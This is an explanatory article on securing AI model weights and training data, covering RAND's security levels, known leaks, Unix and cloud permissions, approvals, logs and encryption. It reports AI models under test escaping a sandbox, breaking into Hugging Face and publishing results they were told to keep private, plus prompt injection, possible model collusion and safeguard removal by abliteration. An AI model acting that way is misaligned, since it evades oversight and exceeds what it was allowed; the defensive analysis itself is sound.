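# Protecting AI model weights and training data from theft and destruction

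## What is being protected, and from whom

The security of AI model weights is the branch of computer security that tries to stop people and programs from copying, altering or destroying the files of a trained AI model. These files are stored on disks like any others, and anyone who can read them can copy them. They are unusual in that they cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Someone who steals the files pays only to run the model, which RAND says costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and a thousand make about 750 words).

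### The files and their sizes

Model weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are known as open-weight models. A current example is Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

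The size of a weight file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers) times the bytes that each one takes up. For Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same line from July 2025, Moonshot put the count at one trillion. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, that comes to

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Engineers can shrink the file by rounding the numbers more coarsely, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. The file takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per number and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Ordinary shops sell pocket-sized drives that can hold the file at any of these sizes.

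A training run can last for months, and hardware fails along the way, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint containing the weights and the optimiser state. The optimiser state is a set of running statistics that the training algorithm uses to calculate how far to move each parameter at the next step. Adam, a very widely used optimiser, keeps two statistics per parameter, and engineers commonly store both, along with a more precise master copy of the weights, at four bytes each. That adds 12 bytes per parameter to the original 2, so a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take about 14 terabytes. The owner needs the optimiser state to resume a crashed run exactly where it stopped, but a thief who only wants to run the model can discard most of the checkpoint.

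RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less exclusive control over it than over the weights.

The code and configuration are tiny compared with the weights. They include the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), the table that splits text into tokens, and the programs that load and run the weights. RAND observes that an engineer could leave with the architecture memorised, and that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. Training methods can be smaller still. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a valuable algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code. The size of the weights therefore gives them some protection, because a transfer of terabytes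 is easier to notice, but it doesn't protect the ideas behind them.

### Theft and loss

Security specialists divide their work into three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and availability means that its owner can use it when needed. Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality, secretly altering some of them violates integrity, and deleting them violates availability.

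RAND's report, the standard reference, deals almost entirely with confidentiality. It covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and excludes integrity and availability, though it acknowledges that both matter. A company could therefore score well on RAND's scale and still lose a model to a single deletion.

Theft of a model is harder to undo than its destruction. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the thief can duplicate it, sell it, publish it or strip out the safeguards that the developer trained in. Open-weight models show how easily safeguards can be removed, because their users have the same access to the weights as a thief would. Some of these users practise "abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries under the search word "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Destroying a copy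 is only a nuisance if another good one survives, because the owner can copy it back. If none survives, the owner must train the model again.

Theft and destruction call for opposing remedies. Every extra copy makes total loss less likely but gives a thief another target. RAND's strictest benchmark for preventing theft calls for encryption keys that nobody can recover by an alternative route, which helps keep out spies but means that losing a key makes the data encrypted with it unreadable.

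Thiergart argues in her talk that destruction deserves more weight than the simple comparison gives it. She is concerned about a period in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors and progress compounds. A developer sabotaged during that period might need days, weeks or months to recover, and might never catch up. She concedes that nobody knows how long is too long. The scenario also depends on a forecast about automated research, but even without that forecast, a backup cannot recover the time lost to sabotage. A backup also helps little if someone altered the weights unnoticed before it ran, because the copy then has the same fault.

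### The life of a weight file

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. One set of weights may pass through all five, and the number of copies grows along the way.

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of many chips, and the software saves checkpoints to shared storage. The engineers who run the cluster and the storage administrators can usually access them. If the developer rents its computers, some of the cloud provider's staff may also have access.

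When the run ends, researchers take the final weights, train them further on smaller sets of data, test them, and try again. Each experiment can leave behind another complete set of weights. Some of these are more dangerous than the released product because they lack its guardrails. Evaluators often work with such "helpful-only" variants, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres.

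Employees and software agents then use the model internally, often well before release. Software agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Neither group normally needs the weight files, because they send the model a request and receive an answer. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted access to read them in full.

The same is true of the customers once the model is on sale. To serve them, however, the developer must load complete copies onto many groups of chips, possibly across several data centres. If a customer insists on running the model on its own premises, a full copy leaves the developer's buildings, and its safety depends on somebody else's administrators. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways attackers get round a good defence, and warns that one such copy is enough to defeat otherwise thorough security.

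### The attackers

Staff are the nearest threat, and they can cause a breach through carelessness alone. RAND describes the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the software had been available for more than two years but had not been installed. Insiders also steal deliberately. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with over 500 documents about chip design. RAND's interviewees disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

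Criminals want money, which they can get by selling what they steal or by extortion. Competitors want to avoid the cost of research. States may want a model for its military or economic value, or want to keep a rival from having it. They use methods that companies seldom face, such as planting job candidates, tampering with equipment and exploiting large numbers of undisclosed software flaws. For a sense of the scale of state activity, RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

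The newest threat comes from software agents that act beyond their instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to meet the goal of the test (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). Transformer describes a separate OpenAI disclosure from around the same time, about an unreleased model that hacked its way onto the internet and published its benchmark results after being told to keep them private. Although the data were test scores rather than weights, this was still exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation's systems without permission. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider.

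RAND sorts attackers by capability, not motive, into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it.

| | Attacker | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 covers amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random. | An SL1 system can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| 2 | OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. | An SL2 system can likely stop most opportunistic professional attacks. |
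| 3 | OC3 covers crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. | An SL3 system can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. |
| 4 | OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. | An SL4 system can likely stop most of these standard operations. |
| 5 | OC5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. | An SL5 system is one for which somebody could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations. |

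The wording at the bottom of the table is deliberately weaker because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. The table has no separate row for an AI agent that already works inside the company. Its access resembles that of the employee in OC3, but its skill may fit a different category.

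### What attackers have taken so far

In 2024, RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The largest version, which has 65 billion parameters and takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, spread quickly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. In January 2024 someone using a pseudonym uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee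 of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights spread from a copy the developer had given to outsiders, and no one appears to have broken into the developer's own systems.

The public record to early December 2026 contains no confirmed theft of weights from closed frontier models, the most capable models whose developers keep the weights private. Only a few cases of weight theft by malicious actors are known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper on letters from the American congressman Ro Khanna. In the autumn of 2026, Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights.

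According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one's own model on the answers of somebody else's. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation can produce a useful imitation, and RAND includes it among the attacks it studies. But the imitator never holds the original model's files, so securing them more tightly would not prevent distillation.

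The closest case to a theft of unpublished weights happened at a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and was breached twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group carried out the first breach. In the second, intruders came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines and reached datasets "and other AI-related data". Fireworks notified customers of the second breach on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Reports differ on what the intruders reached. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the first intruders reached "partially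 created" models in some cases, while Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement, lists model weights among the data compromised in the second breach. None of these reports identifies the weights as those of a closed frontier model. Fireworks specialises in open models, so customers' own adapted versions of such models seem the more likely loss.

The absence of a known case is limited reassurance, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may notice nothing. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Reuters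 could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) retells the report but puts both companies below SL3. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, while OpenAI pointed to its several layers of protection, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. If the assessment is right, both companies can expect to stop most criminals but should not count on stopping, or even noticing, an intelligence agency.

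## File permissions and least privilege

Most thefts and deletions of files go through an account. A dishonest employee uses his own, a hacker takes over somebody else's, and a software agent runs under the one its user gave it. The permissions on that account limit the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, an organisation therefore gives each person or program only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. RAND includes the principle in its lowest security level, SL1, but at that level it recommends only a handful of roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. With roles that broad, the engineers who build the billing page could have the same access as those who train the model.

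### How the system decides who may open a file

Most AI clusters run Linux, a Unix-like operating system. Linux gives every user a number and lets each user belong to one or more groups, which also have numbers. A running program, or process, carries the numbers of the user who started it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these numbers whenever a process tries to open a file. It cannot check who is controlling the process, so anyone who takes over a process gets its access.

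Every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three of the bits (read, write and execute) apply to the owner, three to the group and three to everyone else. On a directory, read allows a process to list the names inside, write allows it to add and remove names, and execute allows it to pass through to the files.

Suppose an evaluation program runs as the user "eval", who belongs to the group "readers". It asks to read the file /models/run7/step9000, which belongs to the user "train" and the group "readers". The file's bits are rw-r-----, which means that the owner may read and write, the group may read, and everyone else may do nothing. The kernel then works through these steps:

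1. It follows the path from the top and checks that the process has execute permission on every directory along the way. One refusal ends the request.
2. It compares the user of the process with the owner of the file. If they matched, the owner's bits would settle the matter, but "eval" is not "train".
3. It compares the groups. Because "eval" belongs to "readers", the group's bits apply, and the kernel opens the file for reading. It would refuse a request to write.
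4. If neither the user nor any group had matched, the last three bits would have applied, and the kernel would have refused.

The kernel stops at the first match, even if a later one would grant more access. It also checks permissions only when a process opens the file. If an administrator later revokes permission, a process that already has the file open can keep reading it, so stopping a thief may also require killing the process.

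A file's nine permission bits can single out only one user and one group. An access control list adds entries for other named users and groups, so an administrator can let an outside auditor read one file without putting her in a group that can read hundreds. These lists tend to grow because people change projects and nobody removes their entries. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, the security team should track which people, devices and programs can reach which resources, and frequently remove unnecessary permissions.

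### Deleting a file

A Unix directory is a table of names that point to files. Deleting a file means removing its name from the table, so the kernel checks for write and execute permission on the directory and ignores the file's own permission bits.

Administrators can make the mistake of marking a finished checkpoint read-only but leaving it in a directory where the whole research group can write. Nobody in the group can edit the checkpoint, but any of them can delete it or replace it with a different file of the same name. Restricting only the directory isn't enough either, because a process with write permission on the file can still erase its contents, even though it can't delete the file itself. To protect a file from destruction, an administrator has to withhold write permission on both the file and its directory.

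On Unix, setting the "sticky bit" on a shared directory allows only a file's owner, the directory's owner or an administrator to delete the file. This keeps colleagues from deleting each other's work, but it does not stop a hijacked training job from deleting the checkpoints it has saved, because the job runs under the account that owns them.

Read permission is enough to steal a file. No setting of the permission bits lets a process read a file but not copy it, because copying means reading the contents and writing them somewhere else.

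### Administrators

Unix systems have an administrator account, "root", for which the kernel skips the ordinary read and write checks. Root can change the owner and permission bits of any file, act as any user, and read the disk directly, bypassing the file system. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary account therefore usually tries to become root next.

Ordinarily, a file's owner decides who else may use it. Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides, and the owner cannot relax it. SELinux, a widely used implementation for Linux, labels every process and file, and its policy lists what each kind of process may do with each kind of file. The kernel allows a request only if both this policy and the ordinary file permissions allow it. The policy can restrict even processes that run as root, so a hijacked web server with root privileges may still be unable to open the model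 checkpoints. But an administrator who can load a new policy or switch off enforcement can bypass these restrictions, so mandatory access control is better at confining programs than administrators.

A read-only mount makes a machine's kernel refuse every write to a storage volume, whatever the permission bits allow. Root on that machine can often remount the volume with writing enabled, so it is safer to enforce the rule on a different computer. Clusters usually keep their checkpoints on storage servers, which can export a directory to named machines and give each one either read-write or read-only access. If the storage server exports the released weights read-only, an attacker with root on a machine that runs the model still cannot alter them.

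The server can also treat requests from another machine's root account as though they came from an anonymous user, a setting called root squashing. But in the traditional configuration of NFS, the classic Unix system for network storage, the server accepts whatever user number the other machine sends, so an attacker with root there can still pose as the training user. Kerberos, which verifies users' identities cryptographically, makes this impersonation much harder.

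### Rights in cloud storage

Unlike Unix, cloud storage services grant reading, writing, deleting and changing the access policy as separate rights. The right to write can still include the power to destroy data. On Amazon S3, a program that writes a file under an existing name replaces the old file unless the customer has turned on versioning. Google Cloud Storage lets a program overwrite a file only if it also has the right to delete. The right to change the policy needs the most care, because anyone who holds it can usually grant themselves all the others.

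A single careless grant of access can expose more data than intended, as happened at Microsoft. Its Azure cloud service lets a user create a signed web address that opens stored data to anyone who has the address. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the creator chooses the permissions (from read-only to full control), the scope (a single file, a container or a whole storage account) and the expiry date. Microsoft (2023) says that one of its employees shared such a link in a public code repository while contributing to open-source AI models. The link was meant to let people download the models, but it gave full control of the entire storage account, and Wiz describes it as lasting forever.

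Wiz, a security company, found 38 terabytes of data behind the link. Microsoft said the exposed data included backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their internal messages, but no customer data. iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed* dates the start of the exposure to July 2020, while Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) dates the link's first appearance to October 2021. Either way, the link stayed open for well over a year. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft closed it by 24 June, according to TechTarget.

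Besides reading the files, an attacker could "delete and overwrite existing files", according to a Wiz finding quoted in Redmond Magazine. The files included models that the public was downloading, which an attacker could have replaced with altered versions. A read-only link to one container, valid for a week and renewed when necessary, would have served the employee's purpose.

### A worked example

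The table below lists sensible rights for a hypothetical training cluster. "Create" means adding new files without changing or deleting existing ones. "Use" means sending requests to a model without being able to read its files.

| Account | Raw data | Live checkpoints | Released weights | Backups | What an attacker in control of the account could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read | Read, create | None | None | Steal the data and the unfinished model; save faulty checkpoints, but delete none |
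| Evaluation job | None | Read | Read | None | Steal the unfinished and released models; destroy nothing |
| Serving system | None | None | Read | None | Steal the released models; interrupt the service, but destroy no stored files |
| Researcher | Read | Use | Use | None | Steal the data; take no weights unless the interface leaks; destroy nothing |
| Backup service | Read | Read | Read | Create | Steal all current files; add faulty backups, but delete none |
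| Storage administrator | Full control | Full control | Full control | None | Steal or destroy everything except the backups |
| AI coding agent | Read a small sample | None | None | None | Steal the sample and the code it works on; spoil that code |

The backup service has to read every file it copies, so its account is one of the best a thief could capture, even though it cannot destroy any files. The owner can reduce this risk by encrypting the files before the service reads them. The storage administrator can do the most damage, so he has no rights over the backups. Someone else has to run them, and a small company may be reluctant to pay for a second person. If one administrator runs both, an attacker who steals that person's password can destroy every copy.

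Unix permission bits cannot let a user create files in a directory without also letting them delete files there, because both require write permission on the directory. A cloud store can come much closer by granting permission to write without permission to delete, and by keeping the old version whenever a program overwrites a file.

A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes, so saving one every hour would fill 336 terabytes a day. The cluster therefore also needs a program to delete old checkpoints, with permission to delete live checkpoints but not to read them. An attacker who took control of this program could not steal anything, but could delete the live checkpoints, and the owner would have to restore them from backups.

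In the table, only the administrator's account can change the released weights. The company publishes new versions rarely enough that it can create a temporary account for each one and delete it afterwards. Evaluators may have more access than they need. They often run test programs written by outsiders, and a malicious program would inherit their permission to read two sets of weights. Many tests only send the model questions and mark the answers, so they could run with the researcher's "use" rights instead.

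The coding agent is riskier than its row makes it look, because the training job may run code that the agent wrote. That code would have the training job's rights, and the permissions on the agent's account wouldn't limit it, so somebody has to review the code before it runs.

### Credentials, approvals and logs

Permissions also don't stop people from misusing access they need for their work. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer Thiergart mentions in her talk, had access to confidential material because he wrote software for Google's data centres. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He allegedly evaded leak-detection software by copying the text into a notes application and converting it to PDFs.

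In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages about chips, networking and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department's summary of the stolen secrets does not include model weights. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge sentenced him on 1 September to a day less than twelve months in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has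 since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Google could hardly have refused Ding all access to the systems he was building. But an employer can grant access for shorter periods, require a colleague's approval for the most dangerous actions, and log activity.

A credential, such as a password or a digital token, proves an account's identity to a computer. A short-lived credential expires after perhaps an hour and covers only the rights its holder asked for, so one stolen from last month's files is useless. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires a physical security key for sensitive work. In its example, staff must use the key again if they last used it more than 60 seconds ago. At SL3, nobody has persistent access, and permissions expire unless their holders renew them. These measures do little against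 an intruder who controls an employee's computer while she is logged in. A training job that runs for months also has to renew its credentials automatically, and an attacker who captures the renewal mechanism can use it to get new ones.

Multi-party authorisation means that a sensitive action needs approval from two or more people. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires several approvals each time, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security. The approval covers a fixed number of copies. Security staff also review each sensitive action before it goes ahead, which RAND admits may cause significant delay. RAND warns in particular that software often has back doors, such as a "force" option that skips approval or a way for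 an administrator to open the files directly.

RAND designed these rules to prevent theft, but they are at least as well suited to preventing destruction. One command can delete a model's last good checkpoint or change the policy that protects the backups. Both actions are rarely urgent, so they can usually wait for a second person's approval. The rule only works if that person checks each request, though, and an approver who receives fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

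Access logs record which account opened what, and when. RAND requires them from SL1. At SL2 the system that stores them must accept new entries but refuse edits, because an intruder with administrator rights would otherwise delete the evidence. At SL3 people inspect samples of what goes in and out, and software looks for anomalies such as unusually heavy traffic. Logs deter staff who know about them and help investigators, but Ding's uploads continued for about a year. Logs can also be wrong about who did what. Prosecutors alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work. Colleagues sometimes give better warning than logs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

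### Using weights without copying them

RAND's SL3 benchmark goes further and takes away direct read access even from authorised staff, who instead work with the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND offers three designs, and a company can use different ones for different jobs.

Under the most restrictive design, the weights stay on the server and researchers can call only functions that the security team has certified. For ordinary use, one function accepts text and returns the model's output. Training a finished model further requires two more functions. The first accepts text in numerical form and returns the results of the model's final layer. The second takes gradients for the final layer (numbers that indicate how its results should change) and returns the corresponding gradients for the input.

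These functions are difficult to certify. One that returns a single weight, given its position in the file, reveals little per call, but a program can call it a trillion times and copy the whole model. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any loss function they like. A loss function scores how wrong the model's output is, and a researcher who can choose it freely can extract the weights from the scores.

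The next design lets researchers run any code they want on a secure server, but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests, as examples, a total of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts. These limits conflict for a model the size of Kimi K2, whose weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per number. One researcher could take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than twice the 5 gigabytes that the 1 percent limit allows. Removing the whole file would take one researcher more than 41 years, but 50 working together could do it in ten months. A company that adopts the quotas should enforce the overall limit too.

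In the third design, engineers can use the weights without restriction inside a locked room. The computers there have no network connection, nobody can plug anything into them, and guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving. A thief could take information out only on paper or in memory. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible research, but more expensive and difficult to scale.

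The main objection to all three is that they would disrupt current research. RAND acknowledges that many workflows meet none of these conditions, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). These tools are built for researchers who have the whole file. Companies would have to rebuild them, which would delay the work of safety researchers, among others.

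An interface of this kind limits what a thief gets, as an incident at Anthropic illustrates. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted it to a few companies. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that one of them had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from information others had leaked earlier.

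Nothing in these reports indicates that the group obtained the weights, despite the word "leaked" in that headline. The group could send requests to the model and read the answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Unauthorised use can still do harm, especially with a model that finds security flaws, and the group reportedly still had access two weeks later. But closing the account ends this kind of use, whereas it would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

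The incident also showed how quickly access spreads. About 40 companies had permission to use Mythos. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought this probably meant thousands of people had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a lucky guess by members of an online forum is weak evidence of that.

### How many people need access

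RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for example to "the low tens". Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, impossible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 to work with the weights in an isolated room, and up to 20 to make copies.

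A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person with access has a probability *p* of stealing the weights, or losing control of an account to someone who will, in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the annual risk is about 2 percent with 20 people, 9.5 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000. This value of *p* is invented, but for any plausible value the risk grows steeply with the number of people.

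The same calculation can also be used to argue against cutting the number of people with access. If a theft requires two people rather than one, the risk with 100 people falls from 9.5 percent to about 0.5 percent, which is lower than the risk from 20 people who can each act alone. The real risk would be higher, because an intelligence agency that has recruited one employee will look for another, and a single flaw in the company's laptops may expose a hundred accounts at once. Even so, a company that needs all hundred researchers can lower the risk without removing eighty of them from the project.

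Drastically cutting access would make researchers less productive. Even Thiergart, who wants companies to reach SL5, says that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI developers. RAND thinks better interfaces can considerably ease this conflict between security and productivity. That seems right, because the most important step is to reduce the number of people who can take a complete copy without anyone else's approval, and few researchers need that power to do their work.

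Outsiders know little about where the leading developers stand on this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos incident, puts them at roughly SL3 and says their policies give little detail about how they would protect higher-risk models. One of its examples of published detail is Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which describes binary allowlisting (a machine runs only programs from an approved list) and limits on outgoing data. The essay says OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for models that have reached its "Critical" threshold, or that OpenAI expects will reach it, whether or not it plans to release them. But according to the essay, OpenAI hasn't made clear what the extra measures would be.

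### AI agents as account holders

If a researcher starts a coding agent from her own terminal, the agent's commands normally run under her user number. The kernel treats them the same as her own commands, and the log doesn't show whether she or the agent ran them. The agent can read or delete any file that she can, including files unrelated to its task. The restricted permissions listed for the coding agent in the table above apply only if the company gives the agent its own account.

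That account should start with no rights and receive only those each task requires, through credentials that expire when the task ends. Agents need tighter limits than people in some respects. They can issue commands far faster than anyone can read the log, so an automatic limit is more useful than a review the next morning. They also read web pages, messages and code written by strangers, any of which may contain text intended to make the agent do something else. If that text works, an outsider can use the agent's permissions without stealing a password.

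An agent doesn't need the weight files, so a company can run the agent's commands on a different machine from the serving system that loads the weights, under a separate account with no permission to access those files. This separation weakens when the agent's job is to maintain the serving system or the training cluster, which is increasingly common at companies that use AI for their own research. In 2026 developers disclosed several incidents in which agents went beyond the scope of their tasks, so misuse of such access is a realistic concern.

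*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of every model they run internally and assess which internal systems each one can reach and what would happen if it became an insider threat. Companies may want to use AI for this work because there are so many models, but the essay warns that the models might collude. The same concern applies when agents approve requests for access to the weights. At least one approver should be human, because another copy of the requesting model provides little of the independence that a second person would.

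## Encryption, keys and protected hardware

File permissions work only while the operating system that enforces them is running. A thief who moves a drive from a server to their own computer can read everything on it as that computer's administrator. Encryption blocks this route by storing the weights in a scrambled form that is useless without a key. For AES-256, a widely used cipher, the key is a random 256-bit (32-byte) number. The owner then has to guard 32 bytes instead of 2 terabytes of weights, but the key's small size also makes it easier to steal or lose.

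### Two layers of keys

Companies usually encrypt large files with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does its cryptography within its own casing and never gives the key out. If E(*k*, *x*) means *x* encrypted with the key *k*, the storage system holds

E(data key, weights) and E(master key, data key).

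To save a checkpoint, the training system generates a new data key and encrypts the file with it. It sends the data key to the module, which returns it encrypted. The system stores the encrypted key next to the file and erases the plain data key from its memory. To read the checkpoint later, a program sends the encrypted key back to the module. The module checks whether the program's account is allowed to decrypt, and if so returns the plain data key.

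This arrangement has several advantages over a single key. The module handles only 32 bytes per file, so it doesn't need to be fast. Each checkpoint has its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only that checkpoint. To replace the master key, the owner has to re-encrypt only the small data keys, rather than every 14-terabyte checkpoint as she would with a single key.

The usual forms of AES also attach a tag that depends on both the key and the contents. If someone without the key alters the file, the tag no longer matches and the decryption program rejects the file. An attacker could still replace the file with an older checkpoint and its valid tag, so the owner needs a separate record of which version is current.

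### What encrypted storage stops

When model weights and training data are encrypted in storage, a stolen drive, a misaddressed backup or a failed drive returned to its manufacturer holds only scrambled data. Encryption also prevents the storage administrator from stealing readable data, provided that someone else controls the master key.

Encryption does not protect against an account that has the right to decrypt. An intruder who takes over the serving system can request the data key from the hardware module, just as the system itself does, and then copy the weights. The intruder doesn't need the master key, which never leaves the module. Cloud storage services often decrypt files automatically for any request they accept, so a link like the one that exposed Microsoft's 38 terabytes works just as well on encrypted storage. The module can log requests, limit their number or require a second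 person's approval, but it cannot control how a data key is used after releasing it.

Encryption does not prevent destruction. An attacker can delete an encrypted file as easily as an unencrypted one, or encrypt it again with their own key and demand a ransom.

Weights also need protection in transit. The two ends of a connection agree on temporary keys, so anyone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for stopping the most capable states. It calls for at least two encryption devices in a row on every link between sites, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against such attackers.

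### Why the weights have to be decrypted

A model works by multiplying its inputs by its weights. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, and multiplying by them produces noise. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is still far too slow for large language models.

The chips therefore need the weights unencrypted whenever the model is running. A serving system loads the weights into the chips' memory when it starts and reads them again for every piece of text it produces, so an unencrypted copy may stay there for weeks. On an ordinary rented server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) can both read the weights on their way to the chips, so anyone who controls either program can copy them.

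### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to shut these people out. The hardware sets aside a protected area, encrypts the area's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and proves to outsiders which software is running inside. Processors had such modes first. Nvidia extended the idea to graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, in 2023 with its Hopper generation, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Its later Blackwell generation works as follows:

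1. The GPU starts up and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software built into the chip. It rejects firmware without a valid signature.
2. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
3. The owner's key service sends a fresh random number. The processor and the GPU each reply with a signed report on their hardware and software, and anyone can trace the signatures back to the manufacturers. This step is attestation. The random number keeps an attacker from sending in an old report.
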